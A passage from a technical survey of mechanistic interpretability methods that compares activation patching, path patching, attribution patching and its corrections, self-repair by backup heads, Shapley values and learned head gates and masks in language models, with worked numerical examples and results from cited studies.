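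Redundancy can also come from a shortcut that works on only one of the prompts. Suppose the clean prompt lists north, east, south and west, then repeats north, east and south. The model can produce "west" by finding the missing item or by copying what followed "south" in the list. If the corrupted prompt repeats north, west and south instead, the missing item is "east", and copying gives the wrong answer. Zeroing the heads that find the missing item might then do much more harm on the corrupted prompt than on the clean one. These heads would look useless if the ablation were run only on the clean prompt.

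### How the corruption and the metric change the ranking

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports how much these choices matter in GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda used the same name task as Li and Janson, with 500 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier researchers had mapped the heads involved, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding random noise to its vector. They then patched each head and counted it as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

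Zhang and Nanda identified different sets of heads when they swapped the name than when they added noise. On clean prompts, the name movers put 58% of their attention on the right name. After a swap they behaved the same way with the two names' roles exchanged, but after noise they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that guide the name movers recovered the whole logit difference after a swap and about half of it after noise. Noise also made one first-layer head seem harmful, although it helps on ordinary prompts. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encountered in training, and they recommend swaps.

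The choice of which word to corrupt also mattered a lot. Swapping the second "John" revealed only one of the three name movers. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost all of their methods detected all three. A list of the heads for a task can therefore omit heads that write the answer if it is based on only one kind of corruption.

The choice of metric also affects which heads are detected. Two heads in GPT-2 small work against the right name. After a swap, the right name's probability averaged only 0.03, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. A head that lowered the probability counted as detected only if its effect was below −0.027. One of the two had an effect of −0.022 and went undetected, but both were detected using the logit difference.

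Heimersheim and Nanda also trust the logit difference most, but warn that it can improve when a patch merely damages the model. In the crow example, $Y$ is 3 in the clean run and −5 in the corrupted run. If a patch disrupts the model so badly that "Yes" and "Black" become equally likely, $Y$ rises to 0 and the recovered fraction is 5/8, although the model has recovered none of its clean behavior. Recording the log-probability of each answer separately would show that "Black" became less likely while "Yes" did not become more likely.

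In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) fix the corrupted prompts in advance so that methods can be compared. They argue that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. For example, if a random name replaces one of the two names, the experiment measures how the model prefers the right name to a random one, rather than to the other name in the sentence.

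### Following a head's effect through the bottleneck

Patching a head lets its effect spread to every later component, while path patching limits that effect to chosen routes. Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to distinguish two cases that look the same under ordinary patching. In the first, head A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B amplifies or cancels part of the effect.

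The researcher first measures how A changes the bottleneck readout. They run the clean prompt with A's output from the corrupted prompt, holding every other head and MLP before the bottleneck at its clean output. The change in the readout is A's direct write on the clean prompt minus its direct write on the corrupted one. Repeating the run without holding the other components fixed gives A's total effect on the readout, including its effect through those components.

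A head that writes at an earlier token than the bottleneck has no direct route to it, so patching that head while holding every other component fixed shows no effect. A head in a later layer must carry the information to the bottleneck's token, and the researcher has to let that head recompute its output. If the first head works by changing where the later one attends, the later head's attention weights must be recomputed too. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, offer a more specific way to trace such links. They isolate low-dimensional signals that components write into tokens and that provably affect where a head attends, then use those signals to trace the circuit for a prompt in one run.

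The next step is to measure how much of A's effect on behaviour passes through the bottleneck. In the four-head example from the earlier discussion of direct writes, the clean readout was 5.0, and A wrote 3.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one. Let $b$ be the readout, and let $u$ stand for everything that reaches the outcome without passing through the bottleneck. Suppose that

$$y = 2b + u$$

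and that $u$ is 4.0 in the clean run. Patching A lowers $b$ by 2.5 and $u$ by 1.0. Four runs divide its effect:

| Run on the clean prompt | $b$ | $u$ | $y$ | Fall in $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 5.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 0 |
| A's corrupted output | 2.5 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Only the readout set to 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| A's corrupted output, readout kept at 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 13.0 | 1.0 |

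The bottleneck mediates 5.0 of the total effect of 6.0, or 83%, and the remaining 1.0 bypasses it. In causal mediation analysis, the 5.0 is the indirect effect and the 1.0 is the direct effect. "Direct" here means bypassing the bottleneck, unlike in "direct write", which means a write straight into it.

By coincidence, A also accounts for 83% of the difference in the readout between the two prompts (2.5 of 3.0). This figure measures how much of the change in the bottleneck comes from A, while the mediated share measures how much of A's effect on behaviour passes through the bottleneck. A head could supply nearly all of a readout and still affect behaviour mostly by other routes, or it could contribute very little to a bottleneck and still act entirely through it.

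As with any edit to the readout, the replacement value should be realistic, so here it should come from a run with A patched. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares swapping a model's whole state with swapping along a learned direction. Freezing the attention weights preserved 0.90 of the effect of swapping the whole state, so little of that effect depended on later heads changing where they attend. Swapping along the learned direction also had effects outside the intended route, largely through changes in attention weights.

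The size of the edit helps to explain this. A token with an attention weight of 0.001 becomes a major target only if its score rises by about $\ln 1000$, or 6.9. An edit along a learned direction can raise the score that much where swapping the whole state doesn't. Even if the edit sets a realistic value along that direction, it can still act through components that don't normally use the direction.

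### When the mediated and bypassing parts don't add up

In the example, the two parts add up to the total because $y$ is a weighted sum of $b$ and $u$. A network's later layers also multiply signals, rescale them and respond only above a threshold. The table shows the effect of the same changes in $b$ and $u$ under three rules for computing $y$.

| Rule for the outcome | Total effect | Change only $b$ | Change only $u$ | Sum of the two parts |
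|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y = 2b + u$ | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| $y = b \times u$ | 12.5 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| $y$ = the larger of $b$ and $u + 1$ | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With multiplication, the routes' separate effects add up to more than the total effect because each route's effect depends on the signal in the other. Under the last rule, either route alone can keep $y$ at 5, so closing just one has no effect. Closing both lowers $y$ to 4.

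Changing the routes in sequence always produces parts that add up:

$$y(b_0,u_0) - y(b_1,u_1) = \big[y(b_0,u_0) - y(b_1,u_0)\big] + \big[y(b_1,u_0) - y(b_1,u_1)\big],$$

where 0 marks the clean values and 1 the values after A is patched. But the answer then depends on the order. For $y = b \times u$, changing $b$ first gives the bottleneck 10.0 of 12.5, or 80%. Changing $u$ first leaves it 7.5 of 12.5, or 60%. Neither order is more correct, so a researcher should report both figures. If they are far apart, a single "mediated share" gives a false impression of precision.

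### Estimating the effects of a thousand patches from one gradient

Patching heads one at a time is expensive. At one run per head, 100 prompt pairs take 115,200 patched runs in Qwen3-8B, before any path patching. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from gradients, which measure how the outcome would respond to a tiny change in each head's output. With $a_h$ as the head's output in the run being patched, $a_h'$ as its output on the other prompt, and $M$ as the outcome, the estimate is

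$$\hat{\Delta}_h = \nabla_{a_h} M \cdot (a_h' - a_h).$$

Each prompt pair needs two ordinary runs to get $a_h$ and $a_h'$, and one backward pass to get the gradients for all heads at once. For 100 pairs, that is 200 runs and 100 backward passes, regardless of how many heads the model has.

The outcome can be a bottleneck readout instead of a logit. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) used the projection of a layer's state onto one feature direction to look for the heads behind features for spatial relations, such as "on top of", in models that take images as well as text. Their corrupted run replaced the image tokens with an average. They took gradients in both the clean and corrupted runs, and the top heads were largely the same.

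That agreement is reassuring because gradients from the two runs can differ greatly when the model is far from linear. Batra and colleagues also showed that the top head attended to relevant parts of the image, but only an actual patch could show that the feature depends on that head.

Attribution patching is exact when the outcome is the readout $d \cdot x$, all other components are held fixed, and no normalisation follows the head. The gradient is then $d$, so the estimate equals the difference between the head's direct writes. Errors arise when the effect passes through later non-linear components.

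#### Saturation

If an outcome is the sigmoid of a number $z$, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, a patch that lowers $z$ from 6 to −6 reduces the outcome from 0.998 to 0.002. The curve is almost flat at $z = 6$, with a slope of 0.0025, so the gradient there predicts a fall of only $12 \times 0.0025 = 0.03$.

| Method | Estimated fall |
|---|---|
| Actual patch | 0.995 |
| Gradient at the start | 0.030 |
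| Gradient at the midpoint | 3.000 |
| Gradient and curvature at the start | 0.206 |
| Average of 10 gradients along the way | 0.995 |
| Gradient and curvature in 5 steps | 0.991 |

Gradients at the starting points would make a head look irrelevant even if it switched this outcome from almost fully on to almost fully off. The midpoint gradient would overstate the head's effect because the curve is steepest there. For smaller changes, the midpoint is often a better choice. *Whose Effect Is It?* derives conditions under which its error is, to leading order, half that of the starting-point gradients.

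### Repairing the estimate

Integrated gradients average the gradients at points along the path from one activation to the other, as in the table's calculation with 10 points. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes node attribution patching (NAP), which scores components, from edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores the connections between them. The versions with integrated gradients are NAP-IG and EAP-IG. The paper also checks that its metric tracks the behaviour under study before using it to rank anything. Without that check, the scores could accurately estimate effects on the wrong outcome.

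AtP*, which Kramár and colleagues introduced in 2024, targets two failures of attribution patching. When a patch changes a head's queries or keys, AtP* recomputes the softmax that turns scores into attention weights, instead of assuming that it responds linearly. The second failure occurs when a head's positive and negative effects nearly cancel in the gradient but not in a real patch. To address this, AtP* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and combines the results.

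Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that such repairs address too small a part of the problem. Let $\delta = a_h' - a_h$ be the change that a patch makes. The error of the simple estimate is then

$$\Delta_h - \hat{\Delta}_h = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{smaller terms},$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how the gradient itself changes as the head's output changes. The smaller terms are small only if the patch isn't too large. For MLP neurons, Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the whole later network with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. The network's was 2 to 66 times larger, with almost no correlation between the two (0.04). Correcting the estimate with only the neuron's own curvature was worse than making no correction.

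They therefore calculate $\delta^\top H \delta$ for the whole network, which takes one extra backward pass per head. For large patches, they divide the change into several steps and correct each one. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task is the "John and Mary" task, and the factual task asks the model to complete a fact.

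| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients (10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Not run |

Five corrected steps remove nearly all of the error on the name task in GPT-2 and Llama, but only a small part of it on the factual task. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error because the patches were too large for one correction. Zhang and Wang report that a single step removes 72–90% of the error for attention heads, but only one of the fourteen model–task pairs in their main comparison improved that much.

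They didn't run integrated gradients on Llama because treating each head separately would take about 25 GPU-days per task. EAP-IG takes far less compute because it follows one path for all components together. But the other components change along that path too, so EAP-IG doesn't estimate the effect of patching one head in an otherwise unchanged run.

Attribution patching can rank heads usefully even when its effect sizes are wrong. On the factual task in Gemma-2-2B, its error on the top components was 52%, but its ranking of heads had a correlation of 0.72 with the true ranking. The lowest correlation was 0.35, in Pythia-410M. A shortlist based on the ranking can still miss important heads. On the name task in GPT-2, attribution patching ranked the 7th most important head 27th because it underestimated the head's effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction raised the head to 12th.

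Zhang and Wang also use the ratio of the correction to the original estimate as a warning sign. In a test on 3,600 components of Pythia-410M, flagging those with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But this threshold flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much.

### What the benchmarks measure

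Mueller and colleagues compared methods in MIB by how well they find circuits, sets of connections that can do a task with everything else patched. They used four kinds of task, including the name task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Their measure, faithfulness, is

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing intact})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing intact})},$$

where $m$ is a logit difference. They evaluate $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so that a method can't win by choosing a convenient size.

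Omitting heads that work against the right answer can raise a circuit's faithfulness above 1. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the whole model, 5 for a circuit that omits such a head, and 0 with nothing intact. Faithfulness is then 1.25. One MIB score rewards the extra 0.25 as better performance, while the other penalises it as a departure from the model. The second is the better choice for explaining a bottleneck, including the heads that lower its readout.

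In MIB, the methods that were best at finding circuits were attribution methods and methods that learn by optimisation which connections to keep. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) later claimed the best results on the same part of the benchmark with GIM, a method that addresses a weakness of gradients in attention. If a head attends equally to two tokens with the same value vector, lowering one token's score shifts weight to the other and may leave the output unchanged. The gradient for each score can therefore be close to zero even though the head depends on the pair. GIM adjusts the softmax gradient to approximate the effect of changing several scores at once.

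When Zhang and Wang tested GIM on individual components, it was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On the name task in GPT-2, GIM's error was 55% and attribution patching's was 18%. A method can score well on MIB by identifying connections that matter jointly and still misjudge the effect of patching each head alone, so a high MIB score doesn't show that a method can accurately measure one head's effect on a readout. Neither MIB nor the component test measures the mediated share, which requires separate runs that change the bottleneck or hold it fixed.

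Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) take a more empirical approach in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. Attribution patching tends to misjudge the same head in the same direction on different prompts of one task, so they patch heads on a few calibration prompts, calculate each head's average error and add it to the estimates for new prompts. For example, if a head's true effect was on average 0.4 larger than its estimate in calibration, they add 0.4 to its average estimate on new prompts.

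Zhang and colleagues tested the correction on the heads of Qwen3-8B and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On factual completion, it cut the error in average effects by 75–79% without any patching on the new prompts. The calibration measurements alone estimated those averages 6 to 15 times less accurately. The researchers project that calibration takes a few thousand prompts to save as much compute as it uses. For a study with a few hundred, it makes more sense to use attribution patching to choose a generous shortlist, add any heads with a high warning ratio, and patch those heads directly.

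## Heads that compensate for each other or act only in combination

A score that comes from changing one head at a time can mislead for two reasons. Later heads may change their outputs to compensate for the missing head, which makes it look less important than it is. Several heads may also matter only in combination, as Bigoulaeva and colleagues reported for some pairs of layers, and then no single head's score reflects the group's effect.

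### When another head fills the gap

In the four-head example, copying head A's corrupted output into the clean run lowers the readout by 2.5 if nothing else changes. Suppose instead that head C is in a later layer and its write rises from 0.3 to 1.5 in response.

| Component | Clean run | Clean run with A patched | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3.0 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Head B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
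| Head C | 0.3 | 1.5 | +1.2 |
| Head D | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| All MLPs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 5.0 | 3.7 | −1.3 |

The readout falls by only 1.3, because C compensates for 48% of what A stopped writing. Researchers call this self-repair, and it makes both heads harder to detect. A's measured effect is about half of its direct effect, and C looks negligible because zeroing it in the clean run lowers the readout by only 0.3. After the patch to A, zeroing C lowers the readout by a further 1.5. The two interventions together lower it by 2.8, while their separate effects add up to 1.6.

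Because the readout is a sum, a researcher can detect compensation before the bottleneck by measuring every write again after the patch, as in the table. Components after the bottleneck can also compensate, and the researcher can detect this by freezing them at their clean outputs and checking whether the behaviour gets worse.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues described self-repair among attention heads in 2022, when they mapped the heads that GPT-2 small uses for the "John and Mary" name task. After they ablated the name movers, other heads, which they called backup name movers, began to copy the right name to the output. The heads that work against the right name also became weaker.

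*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found compensation between whole layers in DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B. It also used a toy model to distinguish self-repair from erasure. Suppose one component writes the value 3 and a later component responds to it. With erasure, the later component subtracts 3 when the first component writes it, so the output is 0 whether or not the first component works. With self-repair, the later component adds 3 only when the first component fails to, so the output is 3 either way. Ablating the first component leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but its signal reaches the output only with self-repair.

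*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) as the most systematic study of self-repair. The 2024 study attributed self-repair partly to normalisation and partly to a few MLP neurons that normally oppose an earlier head. It concluded that the process was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much backup heads in GPT-2 small compensate for the removal of name movers. In the intact model, the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by 2.57. Removing three name movers reduced this margin only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

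The researchers then removed the name movers again and froze the backups at their outputs from the intact run. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the model depends on the backups' response. This was only about half of the 1.11 rise in the backups' direct contribution, possibly because other components also compensated.

#### Searching for backups

To find such heads without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen primary set $S$. The score for head $u$ is the growth in its effect:

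$$c_u(S) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\emptyset} - z_{\{u\}}\big),$$

where $z_M$ stands for the model's logits with the heads in $M$ removed, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in logits. If we use the plain change in the readout instead, C scores 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 in the four-head example. B scores zero, because zeroing it costs 1.5 both before and after the patch to A.

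On the name task, a randomly chosen backup head outscored a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%, where chance is 50%. Gong and colleagues also prove that such methods can't always distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant head, since both may have the same activations, gradients and ablation effects until the primary heads fail. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at a similar depth, the 94% dropped to 40%. The method therefore finds backups for a particular set of heads, which the researcher has to supply.

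Evidence from other tasks is weaker. For twelve sets of primary heads, Gong and colleagues compared each head's score with how much of the repair depended on that head. The rank correlation was positive for eleven of the twelve sets, but its average was only 0.12.

### A backup, or a counterweight that was always there

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating component was already opposing the ablated one, and that ablation releases this opposition rather than switching on a backup. They studied four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, on judging whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the answer.

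A conventional ablation changes such a neuron by one fixed amount, which can't distinguish a switch from a gradual response. Ahmad and colleagues instead moved the neuron through a series of doses $\lambda$, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through a neutral midpoint ($\lambda = 0$) to its value on the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$). They then measured how much each later component contributed to the answer at each dose. The contributions roughly followed straight lines:

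$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Component $r$ is a counterweight if its slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, meaning that its support for the answer grows as the neuron's signal weakens. Of 81 later components, 52 were counterweights, 16 had a positive slope and 13 had no reliable slope. Lines fitted to the contributions at three doses predicted those at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

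In the four-head example, C would be a counterweight if its write were

$$c = 1.74 - 0.48a,$$

where $a$ is A's write. This gives 0.3 when A writes 3.0 and 1.5 when A writes 0.5, the same values as in the table. To test it, the researcher can set A's write halfway, at 1.75. A counterweight would then write 0.9, while a switch would still write 0.3 or would already have jumped to 1.5. The distinction affects the attribution. If C is a counterweight, it cancels 48% of any change in A, including the small changes that occur between ordinary prompts, so the lower figure of 1.3 is A's real net effect on the readout. If C is a switch, small changes in A pass through in full and only large interventions trigger the repair.

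The evidence for counterweights comes from one task, which Ahmad and colleagues ran without a chat template. Most of the components were MLP neurons or single directions in the weights. Their evidence about whole heads comes from the name task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, all with negative slopes. They note that the intermediate doses can confirm a smooth response but can't rule out smooth curves other than a line.

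*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that both kinds of response can occur together. Removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time increased the net response of the backup heads, while heads that normally suppress copied tokens lost almost all of their suppressing effect. Cutting only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected later heads changed how the suppression heads behaved but didn't reproduce the backup heads' response. The two groups seem to react to different signals, at least in that model.

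### Two heads, three arrangements

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) classifies the ways components combine as OR, AND and ADDER gates. The outcome is 1 when the behaviour occurs in full and 0 when it fails. The table shows the damage from removing heads in each arrangement. The interaction is the damage from removing both heads together minus the sum of the damages from removing each one alone.

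| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction | Shapley value of each head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough (OR) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Both heads are needed (AND) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Each head supplies half (ADDER) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Single ablations assign a total of 0 in the first row and 2 in the second, although there is exactly 1 to explain in each. Shapley values, which come from game theory, always add up correctly. To calculate them, start with no heads, add them back in every possible order, and average how much each head raises the outcome when it arrives:

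$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\big],$$

where $v$ is the outcome with a given set of heads working, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of heads that come before head $i$ in order $\pi$. If either head is enough, whichever comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. If both are needed, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each head comes first in half of the orders, so it gets 0.5 in both cases.

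Shapley values alone can't distinguish these arrangements, although the two call for different interventions. Removing one head stops the behaviour under AND but not under OR. For two heads, reporting the interaction alongside the Shapley values is enough to tell the arrangements apart.

Computing exact Shapley values for a set of heads requires the outcome for every combination of them, and a shortlist of 20 heads has 1,048,576 combinations. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) needs only eight because it uses exact Shapley values to divide one head's importance among its queries, keys and values.

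One shortcut is to ignore interactions between more than two heads, as *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) does when it ranks heads for pruning. If any one of three heads is enough to produce a behaviour, this approximation gives each head a value of 0 instead of one third. The paper also calculates its values from the entropy of attention patterns rather than the effects of interventions, so they reflect how varied the heads' attention is, not what the heads contribute to behaviour.

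*Synergy* and *redundancy* also have statistical meanings that don't involve interventions. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) calculates both from the recorded activations of pairs of heads and finds the most synergy in the middle layers. Two heads with overlapping activations may still write to different directions, so statistical redundancy doesn't show that one can replace the other.

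### Joint effects in real models

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, patching layer-1 heads 24, 27 and 28 of Llama2-7B together closed 39% of the word-assembly gap. Patching head 27 alone closed 17%, and patching heads 24 and 28 as a pair closed 7%. These add up to 24%, so the other 15 percentage points appear only when all three heads are patched at once. Patching the layer's entire attention output closed 53%.

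These heads are in the same layer, so changing one doesn't affect the others' outputs, and those outputs add up in the residual stream. The extra 15 points must therefore arise in later components or in the outcome measure. That measure is a cosine similarity, which doesn't rise in proportion to the size of a head's output, so part of the interaction may come from this nonlinearity. Repeating the comparison with a linear readout would show how much.

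Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied a shortcut that involves many heads. Their model, Laya, is a 421-million-parameter encoder rather than a chat model, and it chooses among options that each have a name and a description. When they moved each name onto another option's description, the model often followed the name. They ranked all 448 heads by their individual effects on two sets of options and tested the top heads on two other sets.

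| Intervention | Choices that follow the misplaced name | Accuracy with the original names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Remove the top 10 heads | 66.9% | 87.5% |
| Remove the top 40 heads | 40.6% | 74.7% |
| Remove the top 80 heads | 29.4% | 41.9% |
| Remove 40 random heads (average of five sets) | 70.0% | 89.0% |
| Block attention from each option's marker to its name, layers 14–17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |

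No single head changed the shortcut rate by more than 8.8 percentage points in the selection data. A set of 40 heads had a much larger effect than random heads, but it also damaged ordinary performance. Blocking particular attention connections had a larger effect still and did less damage. The block stopped the marker, the token at which the model scores an option, from attending to the name in every head of four layers, but left the heads' other functions intact.

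Sets of heads therefore explain only part of the shortcut. The more precise cause is a type of connection spread across many heads that also do other work. However, Khan and colleagues built their sets from each head's separate effect, so a method that chose heads jointly might have found a better set.

### Choosing a set of heads

Testing every set of heads is practical only for a short list of candidates. A model with 1,152 heads has 662,976 pairs, about 254 million triples and roughly $10^{62}$ sets of 32.

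Greedy addition avoids this by choosing one head at a time. The researcher picks the head with the largest effect, keeps that intervention in place, measures the remaining heads again and adds the best one. Choosing 32 of 1,152 heads takes about 36,400 runs per prompt. The method can adapt to compensation, because C's effect grows once A is removed, but only if the first step produces some effect. Removing just one of two interchangeable heads does nothing, so nothing leads a search by removal to pick either one first. A search that restores heads to a corrupted run has the same problem when two heads are both needed, because restoring just one does nothing.

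#### Causal Head Gating

Another approach is to adjust all the heads at once. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiply each head's output by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1, just before the output projection. The model's own weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only the gates to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h).$$

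The first term is low when the gated model gives the right text $y$ a high probability. The second term pushes gates towards 1 if $\lambda$ is positive and towards 0 if it is negative. It uses the inverse of the sigmoid function, clipped so that the first term dominates. Without the second term, the gate of a head that doesn't affect the first term could take any value.

Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$. From that starting point they fit them twice more, with a positive $\lambda$ to get $G^+$ and a negative one to get $G^-$. A head that stays on even under pressure to switch off is "facilitating", and one that switches off even under pressure to stay on is "interfering". If the gate simply follows the pressure, the head is "irrelevant". With invented gate values, the scores are:

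| Head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitating: $G^-$ | Interfering: $1 - G^+$ | Irrelevant: $G^+(1 - G^-)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

The method was applied to four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, one of them instruction-tuned. On syntax and commonsense questions, about a quarter of heads had a facilitating score of at least 0.5, and more than 60% had an irrelevant score that high. On mathematics, 53% were facilitating and 39% irrelevant.

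To check the labels, the researchers switched heads off in order of their scores. Removing facilitating heads made the right text less likely, and removing irrelevant heads had almost no effect. Removing interfering heads made the right text more likely until no truly interfering heads were left. They did this with the $G^+$ gates applied, so the results describe heads in that altered model, not the original. Setting a gate to 0 is also a zero ablation, so it causes the distortions described earlier.

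The labels changed a great deal when the researchers repeated the fit with ten random seeds. The table shows the percentage of heads that scored at least 0.5 in the instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Task | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in all ten fits | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 56.1% |
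| Commonsense | 3.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% | 55.7% |
| Mathematics | 18.3% | 74.4% | 0.1% | 47.2% |

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sufficient sets of heads with little overlap, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Redundancy would produce this pattern. When either of two heads is enough, pressure towards 0 can switch off one and keep the other. Two heads that do the same job can then be labelled "irrelevant" and "facilitating", and the labels can swap in the next fit.

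If each syntax fit selected a quarter of the heads at random, about 94% of heads would be selected at least once in ten fits, and almost none would be selected in all ten. The real fits overlapped more than that, but much less than if they had all selected the same heads. An "irrelevant" label from a single fit is therefore weak evidence that a head doesn't matter.

A second version of the method is more directly relevant to instructions. Nam and colleagues trained one set of gates to preserve performance when a prompt describes a task in words and to destroy it when the prompt instead gives ten examples of the task, or the reverse. They trained the gates on five word tasks in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and tested them on a sixth.

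When the sixth task was to turn singular nouns into plurals, gates meant to destroy instruction-following reduced accuracy from 98% to 0% on instructions, but only from 98% to 92% on examples. Gates meant to destroy learning from examples reduced accuracy from 98% to 0% on examples, but also to 21% on instructions. When the gates targeted the other ability, accuracy on instructions stayed high on three of the six tasks and accuracy on examples on four. Some heads thus seem to serve one format more than the other, but the two sets aren't cleanly separate on every task.

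#### Learned binary masks

It is hard to tell from a gate of 0.6 whether a head matters. A binary mask gives a definite list of heads because it either includes or excludes each one. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* learned such masks in instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

Each prompt listed ten candidate tokens. In some runs, the researchers altered the residual stream at one of these tokens by adding a vector that represents a concept, leaving the text unchanged. The model had to give the altered position or answer "none". Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, the three models found the right one in 54%, 44% and 66% of altered runs, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions.

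The masks selected heads to patch at the last token of the prompt. For the "gate-on" mask, the output of head $h$ became

$$z_h = z_h^{\text{clean}} + m_h\,(z_h^{\text{altered}} - z_h^{\text{clean}}), \qquad m_h \in \{0, 1\},$$

in a run without any alteration, and training rewarded a mask if the model then reported a position. The "gate-off" mask did the reverse, copying clean outputs into an altered run to make the model answer "none".

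A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so training gives each candidate head a continuous score. Each run switches on the 32 heads with the highest scores, but training computes the gradient as if the run had used the continuous scores. This technique, called a straight-through estimator, lets training adjust the combination as a whole.

Both masks worked on concepts and candidate tokens that the researchers had kept out of training. On validation data, they had a larger effect than random sets of 32 heads from the same layers. The 32 heads are 2.8%, 3.1% and 4.2% of all heads in the three models. These percentages may understate the share of heads involved in the mechanism, because the search covered only a few middle layers. Within those layers, the masks selected 14% of the heads in Qwen and 25% in Llama and Gemma.

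Patching heads one at a time gave a different result. Most heads had almost no effect on accuracy, but one or two in a later layer had a large effect. These "router heads" help select which position the model reports, while the "gate heads" in the masks influence whether it reports a position at all.

The researchers tested this division by combining the gate heads' outputs from a run altered at one position with the router heads' outputs from a run altered at another. The models named the position altered in the router heads' run in 38–40% of trials and the one altered in the gate heads' run in 3–5%. Giving the router heads outputs from an altered run didn't fully restore the reports when the gate heads had clean outputs. A correct report thus depends on both groups, much as in the AND arrangement, although both can affect how often the model reports a position.

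### Whether the model normally uses the learned set

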